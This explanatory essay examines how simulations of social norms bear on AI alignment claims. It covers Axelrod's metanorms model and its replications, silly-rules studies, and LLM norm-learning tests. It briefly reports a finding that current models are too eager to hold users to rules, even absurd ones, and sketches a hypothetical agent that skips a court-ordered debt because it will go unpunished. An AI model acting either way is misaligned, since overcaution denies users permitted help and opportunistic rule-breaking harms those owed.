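# How far simulations of social norms should guide claims about AI alignment

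## What are norm simulations, and which alignment claims use them?

A norm simulation is a computer model of a group whose members can follow a rule, break it, and react when someone else breaks it. Social scientists have run such models since the 1980s to study how norms arise, hold and collapse. More recently, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act consistently with human values, have begun using them too. AI agents that choose suppliers, screen job applicants or answer customers have to get along with people who enforce many unwritten rules, and no developer can list them all beforehand. Simulations let researchers cheaply and safely study how such rules work. It is much harder to determine whether a finding about a hundred simulated agents holds for real AI systems among real people.

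### Norms, sanctions and the cost of punishing

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group maintain by how they react to those who follow or break it. A common habit is not necessarily a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing teeth in the morning, which almost everybody does but would do whatever their neighbours did. A norm can also shape conduct without anyone visibly following it. Among the Ik, a starving people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied, hunters went out alone to avoid having to share what they caught. Only the norm of sharing explains these solitary hunts, even though no sharing took place on them.

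A sanction is any response to a violation that leaves the violator worse off. Fines and beatings are sanctions, but so are mockery, criticism and exclusion, which are far more common in daily life.

Many norms protect people from harm, but observing some norms has no direct material effect on anyone else's welfare. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls these "silly rules". Its example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men put only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke, though a cold arrow presumably works just as well. One man used bright feathers and made his arrows 2.3 metres long, when the usual length is 1.4 to 1.7. The others mocked him, and the ethnographers describe him as the only man who did not socialise with the rest of the village. The word "silly" refers only to the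 lack of material effects, and the Awá themselves take the rule very seriously.

Modellers usually treat a norm as an equilibrium, a state that no single agent gains by leaving. Driving on the left is an easy example, because nobody wants to drive on the right when everyone else drives on the left. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) classes such cases as conventions, which need no enforcement, and separates them from "essential" norms, where private and common interests conflict. Its example of an essential norm is the one against littering. Carrying rubbish home benefits everyone else but is a nuisance for the person doing it, so each person gains by dropping it unless somebody objects.

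But whoever objects to a violation also loses something. Suppose that in a fishing village of 20 households, each case of overfishing takes 1 point from every household, and a household that delivers a reprimand loses 3 points but prevents the next case. The reprimand saves the village 20 points, but the household that delivers it loses 3 to save itself 1. Each household would therefore rather leave the job to a neighbour, and if they all reason that way, the overfishing continues. This is the second-order problem, in which a norm needs punishers but each member would leave the punishing to others because it makes the punisher worse off.

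One proposed way out is a metanorm, which requires members to punish those who fail to punish violators. It helps only if someone takes on the burden of enforcing it. *Building AI for the democratic matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls the motive for punishing "a challenging open question in the behavioral sciences". People may have an innate taste for punishing, others may enforce a norm that requires them to punish, or they may punish to signal support for a social order whose collapse would hurt them.

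### Three families of simulation

In an agent-based model, many individual agents follow specified rules, and the researcher observes what pattern emerges in the group. An evolutionary model adds selection, which makes higher-scoring strategies more common, and mutations, which occasionally change strategies at random. To simulate the fishing village this way, a researcher could give each household two settings, one for whether it overfishes and one for whether it reprimands. After each season, the households with the fewest points copy those with the most, and a few settings change at random. Households that reprimand lose 3 points each time, so they become rarer as others copy more successful households. Once they are rare, overfishing scores higher and spreads. That outcome is easy to predict, but adding a metanorm or letting households leave makes it harder, which is why people run the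 program. Not every agent-based model includes evolution. In the silly rules study by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a hundred agents repeatedly decide whether to stay in their group, using experience to estimate how many of the others punish.

In the village simulation, "reprimand" is a built-in action that is switched on or off. Multi-agent reinforcement learning avoids this shortcut by training several agents at once in a shared environment, where each learns by trial and error from its own reward. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) formally classes this method as a kind of agent-based modelling. The paper explains that a modeller who writes down a table of payoffs has to know or assume how everyone's actions combine to produce them, while one who builds a small simulated world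 can leave the agents to find out.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which agents move around a grid and eat coloured berries for 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, but the harm starts only 100 steps later, so agents struggle to learn which berry caused it. A taboo can deter them from eating the poisonous berry even if they haven't learned that it is harmful. An agent that eats a taboo berry appears in a different colour to the others, and any of them that then hits it with a "punishing beam" nets 15 points while the offender loses 35. The agents see raw pixels and start with no knowledge of the game, including how to aim.

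In the newest family of simulations, the agents are large language models acting on text prompts. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) sets up something like a debating club. A newcomer has to answer hard exam questions and does better if it can read the other members' reasoning, but they share it only when the newcomer's messages obey a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". Otherwise they reply "No response", and nobody tells the newcomer what it did wrong. The norms are deliberately odd because language models have read a great deal about ordinary manners, so experimenters who used those could not tell learning from recall.

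None of these three models lets agents decide whether to punish when punishing would leave them worse off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fix in advance which agents punish, Köster and colleagues reward the punisher, and in the debating club the refusals are part of the protocol. The models therefore don't show how a group gets past the second-order problem. That is a fair simplification for researchers studying something else, but it matters for any argument that AI agents ought to punish.

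### Normative competence and normative compliance

Normative competence connects these simulations to AI. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell define it as the computational ability to detect social sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that provoked them, and adjust, all in a normative setting the agent did not know in advance. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) says that a person dropped into any human community, at any place and time, could work out its norms by watching, without bringing a list. Hadfield contrasts this with the usual approach to alignment, which is to collect people's preferences or write down principles and train them into a model.

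The essay's cases show why a list can't cover every situation. In one, an AI agent selects suppliers for a large retailer on price, quality and reliability, and a long-standing supplier is accused on social media of not paying taxes. The retailer's instructions don't cover whether the agent should drop the supplier over this accusation, or over the same finding by a lower court. The answer differs between communities and may change by next year.

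It can be hard to trace a sanction to its cause. When Wynn and colleagues gave individual club members harmless quirks that nobody enforced, newcomers copied the quirks along with the norm, even when this used up a tight word limit. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Every background agent had the same irrelevant habit, and the model never mistook it for the norm, though it kept perfect scores on only six of eight norms. This was an easy test because the model had already mastered all eight norms without the distraction.

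Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell also give a formal version. Write $\theta$ for a normative setting. It consists of a classification $C$, which labels each action in each situation as permissible or not; a sanctioning scheme $\sigma$, which describes how others respond to violations; and the equilibrium behaviour $\pi^*$ that goes with them. The newcomer does not know $\theta$. It has beliefs about it, updates them as it goes, and collects payoffs that include both material gains and the sanctions it runs into. Let $\mu$ be the spread of settings it might land in, and $V_\theta(\pi)$ the total payoff it can expect from behaving according to policy $\pi$ in setting $\theta$. Then the agent is competent to within $\varepsilon$ if, averaged over the settings,

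$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\left[V_\theta(\pi^{\text{informed}}_\theta)-V_\theta(\pi)\right]\le\varepsilon$$

where $\pi^{\text{informed}}_\theta$ is the policy of an agent that knows the setting from the start. In words, the newcomer earns nearly as much as an insider would, and $\varepsilon$ is what its ignorance costs.

Competence is therefore always relative to $\mu$, so an agent that does well across a range of offices may do badly in a monastery. Also, $\varepsilon$ often has a lower bound above zero. When a newcomer can discover a rule only through penalties for its own violations, even a perfect learner will pay for its first mistakes. A newcomer who can learn from other people's punishments will be punished less.

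NormGym comes close to measuring this. Li and colleagues place a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar setting with a hidden arbitrary norm, give it 200 steps to observe and act, and then test whether it can run its errands without any violations. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, and in 90.7% when the experimenters told it the norm. That difference of almost 47 percentage points is similar to $\varepsilon$, but measured in success rates instead of payoffs. Much of it seems to come from failing to learn from what happens to others. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that it had to keep its distance from agents of another group. It observed others break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but dropped the rule only after it was penalized itself.

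Nothing in the definition of competence requires an agent to behave well when it can get away with behaving badly. For that the essay has a separate notion, normative compliance: keeping to a community's norms even where a violation would probably go unpunished. Its authors measure it by "sanction regret", the discounted number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond what the equilibrium behaviour would include. With $v_t=1$ whenever the agent's act at time $t$ is one the community classifies as impermissible, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, this comes to

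$$SR(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t v_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t v_t\Big]$$

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell write that "A competent agent is effective, while a compliant agent is trustworthy." Suppose the retailer owes money to a small supplier under a court judgment, and its agent calculates that the supplier cannot afford to pursue the debt. Not paying may raise the agent's payoff, so competence alone gives it no reason to pay. The unpaid debt still adds to its sanction regret, whether or not anyone notices. An agent can also be compliant without being competent, since one that does nothing may break no rules but will earn nothing.

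In NormGym every violation draws an immediate public penalty, and in the debating club every violation draws a refusal. An agent that obeys out of principle would therefore get the same score on the existing tests as one that obeys only to avoid the penalty.

Philosophers who work on AI use the phrase "normative competence" differently. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Seth Lazar defines it as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, above all moral reasons. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, knowing which actions the reasons support, from practical competence, being disposed to take them. In the MINT Research Lab's *Alignment is normative competence in action*, Lazar's group mostly assesses whether a model notices what matters in a case and reasons coherently from it, rather than grading its verdicts, since reasonable people disagree about those. The abstract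 of *Normative alignment*, an invited talk at the machine learning conference ICML, links competence to "thick" value concepts such as duty of care.

This difference affects which agents count as competent. In a workplace where colleagues shun anyone who reports a safety fault, an agent that notices the shunning and keeps quiet is both competent in Hadfield's sense and compliant. It has probably failed in Lazar's sense, because the danger is a reason to speak. The simulations described above measure only competence in responding to sanctions.

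### Three claims about AI

Three claims about AI draw on this work or are closely related to it. All three come from Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and various collaborators. Hadfield also co-wrote both silly rules simulations and both language model tests, so agreement among these papers is not independent confirmation.

Claim (a) is that dense sets of rules, silly ones included, make norms easier for AI to learn. After defining $\varepsilon$, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell "hypothesize" that the shared structure of human norm systems, such as dense rule sets and legible institutions, makes high levels of competence possible, and they cite the 2018 silly rules study for dense rule sets. The intuition is that someone who sees dozens of small rules enforced every day learns how enforcement works much faster than someone who has to wait for a serious offence. The agents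 in the 2018 study, however, know every rule from the start and are unsure only how many of the others will punish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that silly rules "can increase legibility for AI systems as well", but they are extrapolating from groups of simulated humans.

Claim (b) is that AI agents should take part in sanctioning, for instance by refusing to do business with a firm that flouts the law. The 2026 essay introduces this with "We also think", as a position rather than a result or formal hypothesis. It argues that if AI trading partners who would keep dealing with a cheat replace human partners who would walk away, cheats lose less business. It reports no simulation of this. Lazar's finding that current models are already too eager to hold users to rules, including absurd and unjust ones, is a reason for caution. The 2018 paper leaves open how important it is for AI to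 help enforce silly rules, and raises the concern that enforcement by robots might harden arbitrary norms and spoil their value as a signal.

Claim (c) is that AI agents that ignore silly rules could destabilise human groups. The 2018 study leaves this to future research, asking whether a large influx of such agents, self-driving cars for example, would weaken a group in the same way as having fewer silly rules. The 2026 essay argues more broadly that AI agents unable to predict and act on a society's norms risk destabilising democracies, but it does not single out silly rules. In the 2018 study, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported that silly rules benefited groups whose members had become unsure of one another, provided the rules were a small enough burden. Wynn and colleagues cite that study in support of a statement that goes further than this finding, that silly rules are "essential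 to the stability of the normative system". If that were so, claim (c) would very nearly follow.

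## Did Axelrod's model show that punishing non-punishers sustains a norm?

The best-known evidence that metanorms can solve the second-order problem is a simulation that the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1986. In it, a metanorm kept a norm going for a hundred generations under one set of rules and payoffs. When other researchers later ran the model for longer, or changed details that Axelrod had no strong reason to prefer, the norm often collapsed.

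Axelrod (2006), looking back on *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, traced the model to five years spent studying how two selfish players who meet repeatedly can come to cooperate. The simplest version of that game would not sustain cooperation in a larger group unless something stopped free riders. Two players can punish each other by withdrawing cooperation. In a group of twenty, this also punishes the innocent, whereas a norm lets members punish only the violator.

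### The model

Each of the 20 agents has two settings. Boldness governs how readily the agent breaks the norm, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a violation it sees. Each setting takes one of eight values from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7, and the program assigns the starting values at random.

In each round, every agent gets one chance to "defect", or break the norm. The program draws a random number S between 0 and 1, which is the chance that any given other agent will see the defection. The agent compares S with its boldness and defects if its boldness is higher. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1. Any agent that sees the defection may then punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9.

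Suppose one agent defects, four others see it, and two of them punish the defector. The defector ends up with 3 − 18 = −15 points, the two punishers with −3 each, and the other 17 agents with −1 each. The two witnesses who did nothing therefore scored higher than the two who punished.

Each generation lasts four rounds, after which the program adds up the scores. Agents at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of themselves, agents at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. The program stores each setting as three binary digits, and each digit has a 1% chance of flipping when the program copies it. With 20 agents, about one digit flips per generation. A single flip can change an agent's behaviour a lot, for instance by cutting its vengefulness from 7/7 to 3/7.

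Axelrod ran this basic version five times for 100 generations each. Two runs ended with very bold agents that hardly ever punished, two with agents that rarely defected and rarely punished, and one with something like a norm. He concluded that the norm would collapse in the long run, and later work confirmed this. A punisher loses 2 points while its target loses 9, so punishing a single defector can improve the punisher's relative position. When there are many defectors, however, the second-order problem returns.

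The metanorm version adds a penalty for agents that see a defection and don't punish it. Each of the 18 remaining agents notices this lapse with the same chance S and may then punish the witness. The punisher loses 2 points and the witness loses 9, the same losses as when an agent punishes a defector. A single vengefulness setting determines how likely an agent is to punish, whether the target is a defector or a non-punisher. Axelrod again ran five simulations of 100 generations. The norm took hold in all five, with high vengefulness and very little boldness. Axelrod concluded that the metanorms game "can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough".

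### A thousand longer runs

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both versions from the published description and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. In the metanorm version, the norm was in place after 100 generations in almost every run, as Axelrod had reported, but it usually collapsed as the runs continued. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, report that nearly 70% of these runs ended in collapse.

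The longer runs also undercut Axelrod's condition about favourable starting points. Mutation can in principle turn any population into any other in a single step, however unlikely that step is, so the share of time the model spends in each state over the long run is the same wherever it starts. The online appendix *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out that this depends on mutation. Without it, a population whose members all had the same strategy would keep that strategy for ever. Because the model includes mutation, a good start improves the norm's chances only for a while.

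Galan and Izquierdo insist that their paper is not a critique of Axelrod, because nobody had the computing power for such an analysis in 1986. Axelrod's five metanorm runs totalled 500 generations, while theirs totalled as many as a billion. The lack of computing power is a good defence of Axelrod as a researcher, but it doesn't make his 1986 result stronger evidence.

Galan and Izquierdo also consider a more substantial reply, that the long run may not matter. Real societies keep changing, so the state that a fixed model reaches after hundreds of thousands of generations may have no counterpart in the world. They answer that nobody knows how long a generation is meant to be. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the model takes around 300,000 generations to approach collapse with Axelrod's mutation rate. That is about 800 years if a generation is a day, and 34 years if it is an hour. Galan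 and Izquierdo add that a short run can only show whether metanorms delay a collapse, which is hardly a question that needs a model. Finding out whether metanorms can prevent a collapse for good requires looking at the long run.

The reply partly answers the million-generation result, because a norm that outlasts everyone who follows it is stable enough for most purposes. But some of the other changes that Galan and Izquierdo tried make the norm collapse much sooner, and the reply doesn't address those.

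### Why the norm wears away

A group in which everybody punishes every violation they see can show why the norm is fragile. Selection in this model depends on how agents' scores compare with one another. A defector gains 3 points and each of the others loses 1, which puts the defector 4 points ahead.

Each of the 19 others sees the defection with chance S and then punishes it, so the defector can expect to lose 19 × 9 × S = 171S. Each of the others can expect to pay 2S for punishing. Relative to them, the defector therefore loses 171S − 2S = 169S, and defection pays only if

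$$4>169S,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad S<\frac{4}{169}\approx 0.024.$$

A player gains by defecting only when each of the others has less than a 2.4% chance of noticing. Punishment of non-punishers doesn't affect this threshold, because this group has no non-punishers.

Galan and Izquierdo prove that, if boldness and vengefulness can take any value between 0 and 1, the metanorm version has exactly two evolutionarily stable states, where any single mutant scores worse than everyone else. All agents have vengefulness 1 and boldness 4/169 in the cooperative state, and vengefulness 0 and boldness 1 in the other, where the norm is gone. The cooperative state is not an equilibrium in the usual sense, because an agent that cared only about its own points would weigh a gain of 3 points against an expected loss of 171S and stop defecting at a slightly lower S. Selection favours a little more defection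 because defecting also lowers everybody else's score.

A witness in the same group loses 2 points if it punishes a defection. If it lets the defection pass, each of 18 others has a chance S of noticing and taking 9 points from it, an expected loss of 162S. Leniency therefore loses fewer points when S is below about 0.012. In a well-behaved group, the few defections that still happen are very hard to see, so an agent that ignores one will probably go unpunished. If boldness falls somewhat below 4/169, lenient agents start to outscore vengeful ones. As they spread, fewer agents are left to punish leniency, which makes leniency safer still. Eventually there is so little punishment that boldness raises an agent's score too.

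In the actual program, the norm can also collapse in another way, which probably matters more. Because boldness moves in steps of 1/7, no agent can have a boldness of 4/169. The nearest values are 0, at which an agent never defects, and 1/7, at which it loses about 1.2 points per round relative to a fully vengeful group. So boldness falls to 0 and defection stops. Every agent then scores exactly zero, vengeful or not, so selection no longer favors any level of vengefulness. Vengefulness can now drift, which means it rises or falls purely by chance, depending on which agents the program copies.

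Vengefulness can drift quickly. In an example from Mahmoud and colleagues, 20 agents that never defect have an average vengefulness of 0.71, and one round of random copying lowers it to 0.55. Suppose it has fallen to 1/4 when a mutation produces an agent with some boldness. The agent's expected punishment is then only a quarter of what it was, and it gains by defecting whenever S is below about 16/169, or 0.095. A mutant with boldness 1/7 now outscores the others and spreads. Vengefulness sometimes drifts back up in time to prevent this, but over enough generations a bold mutant is likely to appear while vengefulness is low.

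Restoring the norm is much harder. In a group where everyone always defects and nobody punishes, a single fully vengeful mutant would punish nearly all the defectors it saw and all the agents it caught ignoring them. With Axelrod's parameters, it would lose about 250 points per round by punishing, while each of the others would lose only about 60 from its punishments, so selection would remove it at once.

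### Small changes with large effects

Galan and Izquierdo found that the norm collapsed much sooner, and for longer, when the mutation rate was lowered from 0.01 to 0.001, even though fewer bold mutants appeared. Mahmoud and colleagues read the results as showing a collapse after about 25,000 generations. Frequent mutations had helped the norm by regularly producing defectors, which gave vengeful agents an advantage before vengefulness could drift far. At the lower rate, a mutation occurs only about once every eight generations, so vengefulness has more time to drift.

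Galan and Izquierdo also questioned the size of the metanorm payoffs. In one round of the original model, an agent can gain at most 3 points by defecting, but it can lose up to 171 for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. They quote the social scientists Yamagishi and Takahashi's observation that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting, but seldom grumble at colleagues for not complaining about it. So they divided both metanorm payoffs by ten and changed nothing else. An agent that punished a non-punisher now lost 0.2 points, and the non-punisher lost 0.9. The norm collapsed quickly and did not recover.

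A witness still loses 2 points by punishing a defector, but now expects to lose only 16.2S by letting the defection pass, so leniency is better whenever S is below about 0.12. Against a fully vengeful group, a player gains by defecting only when S is below 0.024. Witnesses have no reason to punish defections at those values, so the cooperative stable state disappears.

Mahmoud and colleagues consider this outcome obvious, because an agent can now lose more points by enforcing the norm than by being punished for not enforcing it. Their objection is reasonable, and a fuller test would vary the payoffs one at a time. But their explanation also means that Axelrod's result requires people to punish a bystander's inaction severely. Axelrod assumed that they do when he set the penalty for both offences at 9 points, so his simulation cannot be evidence for it.

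Another change concerned how successful strategies spread. Axelrod's theory only needs the more successful agents to leave more copies, and many procedures do that. Galan and Izquierdo tried three others:

- a random tournament, which repeatedly picks two agents and copies the one with the higher score;
- a "roulette wheel", which gives each agent a chance of copying in proportion to how far its score exceeds the lowest one;
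- average selection, which copies everyone at or above the average twice and removes the rest.

The results differed substantially, especially in the short run. All three procedures involve more chance than Axelrod's, so vengefulness can drift further in one generation and the group leaves the cooperative state more easily. With the random tournament, the norm collapsed quickly and, in the long run, was collapsed almost all the time. The idea that people imitate success gives no reason to prefer Axelrod's procedure to a tournament.

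Surprisingly, the norm held in almost all runs when Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10. A defector in a fully vengeful group then gains 10 + 1 = 11 points relative to the others, so defecting brings a net gain up to a chance of detection of S = 11/169, or about 0.065. The stable state therefore contains somewhat more defection, at chances of detection high enough for the others to catch lenient witnesses too. In the program, which uses steps of 1/7, an agent with boldness 1/7 now loses only about 0.15 points per round in a fully vengeful group, compared with 1.2 before, so slightly bold agents survive longer and their defections keep vengefulness in use. Reducing the punishment for defectors had a very similar effect.

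Galan and Izquierdo suggest that, where metanorms exist, norms that people are often tempted to break may be easier to enforce, because metapunishers get more practice. This could be true of some human norms, but this model alone is not a good reason to believe it, because the effect arises from vengefulness having no function in the model when nobody defects. Galan and Izquierdo add that the argument depends on a strong link between willingness to punish defectors and willingness to punish non-punishers. Without that link, they expect agents who obey the norm but leave enforcement to others to take over.

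### A tie rule, and a more favourable replication

The reversal was also sensitive to details. Axelrod's description is unclear about what happens when all 20 agents have the same score, which is the usual situation once defection has stopped. The average and the standard deviation are then both zero, so every agent technically qualifies for two copies. Galan and Izquierdo's program makes two copies of every agent and deletes half the copies at random. Mahmoud and colleagues thought this made little sense, because double copies are supposed to reward better scores, so in this case they copied each agent once.

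With that change, only 128 of 1,000 runs of a million generations (13%) ended in collapse, compared with nearly 70% without it. Deleting half the copies at random lets vengefulness drift a long way in each generation, while copying everyone once leaves it unchanged until the next mutation. Much of the long-run collapse under Axelrod's own settings therefore results from an incidental choice in the code. Galan and Izquierdo had warned in a note that a different treatment of ties could significantly alter the long-run results. But even with the change, the norm failed more often than in Axelrod's five runs, which all succeeded. The tie rule also doesn't explain why the norm falls so quickly when the metanorm payoffs are a tenth of the size, since selection itself then favours leniency.

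Mutation also seemed to have a different effect in this version. At a rate of 0.001, Mahmoud and colleagues saw the norm collapse in 20 of 50 runs of 400,000 generations, which agrees with Galan and Izquierdo that lower mutation can hurt the norm. But at 0.0001, no run collapsed. In further batches of ten runs at various rates, collapse was most common near 0.005, where it happened in 80% of runs, though ten runs per rate give only a rough estimate. The norm may also have survived better at the lowest rate partly because a run of fixed length then contains far fewer of the mutations needed for a collapse.

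They also removed mutation, expecting this to guarantee the norm, but it didn't. Vengefulness stayed high in almost all runs, but in some of them boldness did too, so agents kept defecting and punishing one another indefinitely. The random starting mix determined the outcome within the first generation, and running the model longer made no difference.

Prietula and Conway (2009) reached a more favourable verdict in *The evolution of metanorms*. They judged five runs of 100 generations too few for stable results, so they used 100 runs of 1,000 generations. Metanorms greatly reduced defection, and they concluded that their results "conditionally support the original". This is compatible with the reversal, since 1,000 generations is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands over which Galan and Izquierdo saw the norm fail. Prietula and Conway don't cite that earlier paper. Unlike the other rebuilds,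 their program recombines strategies, giving a new agent the boldness of one successful agent and the vengefulness of another.

Axelrod's model linked each agent's tendency to punish non-punishers to its tendency to punish defectors. He thought this link was essential because agents could otherwise stop punishing non-punishers, then stop punishing defectors, and the norm would collapse. Prietula and Conway let the two tendencies evolve separately, and the norm survived even though agents were about 40% less inclined to punish non-punishers than to punish defectors. So the metanorm can work with less enforcement than Axelrod assumed, at least over 1,000 generations. Galan and Izquierdo expected unlinked agents to stop enforcing the norm in the long term, but these runs are too short to test that.

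Prietula and Conway also rebuilt Axelrod's version with two unequal groups, 20 strong agents and 10 weak ones. A defection hurts only members of the other group, and only they can punish it. Members of an agent's own group punish it for letting a defection go. A strong agent's punishment takes 9 points from a weak defector, but a weak agent's takes only 3 from a strong one. With a single vengefulness setting, metanorms reduced defection somewhat, but boldness remained too high for Prietula and Conway to call it a norm. With separate settings, the metanorm sustained a norm only among the weak agents, who largely stopped defecting while the strong group carried on as before.

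### Who can see whom

In all these versions except the one with two groups, every agent may notice and punish every other. Galán, Łatek and Rizi (2011), in *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, placed 50 agents on networks where they could observe and punish only those they had links to, although a defection still hurt everyone. To punish a non-punisher, an agent needed links to both the non-punisher and the original defector. The outcome depended strongly on the structure of the network. In their analysis, cooperation is more likely when more of a fixed number of links form closed trios, in which all three agents are linked to each other. Adding links without adding trios makes cooperation less likely. They write that metanorms "cannot be considered universal" as a solution to such dilemmas, because so much depends on context.

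Axelrod's agents also know more than real ones could. In *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems* (2015), Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues adapted his 1986 metanorms model for systems such as file-sharing networks, where participants are tempted to download without uploading and no central authority can stop them. Axelrod's agents copy the strategies of successful agents, which requires knowing their boldness and vengefulness, but these are private in a real network. His agents can also punish others for ignoring a violation that they did not see themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues replaced copying with learning from experience, and let agents punish a non-punisher only if they had seen the original violation.

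## What happened when other models of cooperation were rebuilt?

Axelrod's metanorm result depended partly on how the program copied agents with equal scores, a detail that has nothing to do with norms. Researchers found similar problems when they rebuilt other well-known models of cooperation. A result is called an artefact when it comes from an incidental choice in how a model was designed, coded or run rather than from the mechanism under study.

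Galan and Izquierdo describe three places where artefacts can enter. A design artefact comes from an arbitrary assumption that the modeller expected not to matter, such as which agents count as neighbours. An implementation artefact can arise when someone turns a description in ordinary language into a program, because more than one program usually fits the description. A running artefact comes from how the computer executes the code. For example, computers store most fractions inexactly, so five 1.4s do not add up to exactly 7 in standard computer arithmetic, as Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) point out in *Robustness and fragility*. An agent that earns 1.4 from each of five partners should tie with one that earns 1 from each of seven, but a program that adds the payoffs one by one may rank one above the other.

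### Cooperation through similar tags

In 2001, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod published a model in *Nature* in which agents help one another without remembering who helped them. Each of the 100 agents has a tolerance and a tag, an arbitrary number between 0 and 1. In every generation, each agent meets a few others at random and gives to those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. Each time, the donor loses 0.1 points and the recipient gains 1 point. The program then compares each agent with another picked at random and copies whichever scored higher. Each copy has a 10% chance of getting a new random tag and a 10% chance of a slight change in tolerance.

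In Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod's model, 73.6% of meetings ended in a donation when there were three meetings per generation. This is surprising because an agent with a low tolerance gives less than others with similar tags but receives just as much, so one would expect low tolerance to spread until nobody gives. They concluded that giving to others with "sufficiently similar" inherited tags can establish cooperation without reciprocity.

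Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, built two new versions of the model. These agreed closely with each other, and with the original when agents had three or more meetings per generation. With two meetings, however, the first new version had a donation rate of 42.6%, about ten times the published 4.3%. The rates also differed when donors had to give up more. At 0.5 points per donation, the rate was 45.9% in the new version and 24.7% in the original.

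The difference came from how ties were broken. In the published description, the agent with the higher score leaves offspring, but there is no rule for equal scores. Edmonds and Hales had broken ties at random. When they always kept the agent whose turn it was, the donation rate with two meetings fell to 4.4%, almost exactly the published figure, whereas always copying its randomly chosen opponent gave a rate of 49.6%.

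The rule for breaking ties matters when nobody in the population has given anything yet, because all scores are zero and every comparison is a tie. If each agent keeps its place, the tags stay as varied as before. If the program breaks ties at random, it copies some agents twice, and the two copies have exactly the same tag. They will then always give to each other, because a difference of zero can't be larger than anyone's tolerance. Random tie-breaking therefore creates the small groups from which cooperation can spread.

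The forced giving between identical agents was a bigger problem than the ties. Edmonds and Hales changed the rule so that an agent gave only if the difference in tags was strictly smaller than its tolerance. An agent with zero tolerance could now refuse everyone, including its own copies. Donations fell to 0.0% at every setting they tried.

They then restored the original rule but fixed tolerance at zero, so that agents could give only to others with identical tags. With three meetings and random tie-breaking, the donation rate was 75.3%, slightly higher than the 73.7% with tolerance on, so tolerance of merely similar agents had not increased donations. Finally, they restored tolerance and added a very small random error whenever the program copied a tag, which made parents and offspring similar but not identical. The donation rate dropped from 73.7% to 4.0%. If similarity had been sustaining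 cooperation, such a small error should have made little difference.

Edmonds and Hales therefore made a narrower claim, that compulsory giving to agents with identical tags can establish cooperation where groups of clones can copy themselves exactly. Hardly any human group meets that condition, though identical copies of a computer program might. At the setting with three meetings, the replication had matched the published result, with a donation rate of 73.7% against 73.6%, but the original explanation for that result was wrong.

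### Trust in strangers

Surveys and laboratory studies have found that Americans are more likely than Japanese people to trust strangers, although many people expect a collectivist culture like Japan's to encourage trust. In 2002, Michael Macy and Yoshimichi Sato proposed an explanation in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They based it on a model of 1,000 agents living in neighbourhoods of 10 to 100. In each round, an agent looks for a partner either in its neighbourhood or in an open market, which offers more choice but also more strangers who may cheat. Agents learn from their own results and from successful neighbours whether to enter the market, whether to cooperate, and whether to trust the signs of character that strangers display.

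The main variable in Macy and Sato's model was mobility, the rate at which agents move between neighbourhoods. At low mobility, agents dealt only with neighbours. Moderate mobility let them meet enough outsiders to learn whom to trust, but trust broke down when mobility was close to the maximum. Macy and Sato wrote that this pattern should "raise a warning flag for the U.S."

Will and Hegselmann (2008), in *A Replication That Failed*, tried to rebuild the model from the article and had to guess what it meant in several places. For example, the article said that agents give "the appropriate signal", which could mean an honest signal or the one that best serves a cheat. In their version, moderate mobility increased trust, as in the original. But trust did not break down even at maximum mobility, so they did not reproduce the result behind the warning.

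In *Reply to Will and Hegselmann*, Macy and Sato (2008) answered that a simulation can generate hypotheses but cannot prove them. They wanted readers to treat their results only as "existence proofs", which show that mobility could explain the difference in trust under certain conditions. They also noted that a steady rise in trust supported their explanation better than their own results did, since the breakdown contradicted it. At some other settings, they reported, neither the rise nor the breakdown appeared. This reasonably defends the model as a source of ideas, but an existence proof is not enough to justify a warning to a real country.

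Will and Hegselmann also wrote that they had asked for the model's source code in several emails. Macy and Sato found two emails with questions about the model but no request for code, and Macy regretted not having offered it.

Macy and Sato then supplied their code, and Will (2009), in *Resolving a Replication That Failed*, found a rule in it that their article had not mentioned. Agents that had just moved did not update their inclination to enter the market until they had spent at least one round in the new neighbourhood. Will thought this was most probably unintended. A new version with this rule closely matched the original results, but without the rule, mobility had no effect on trust in strangers. Both versions are public in the Computational Model Library under the title *Replicating the Macy & Sato Model*.

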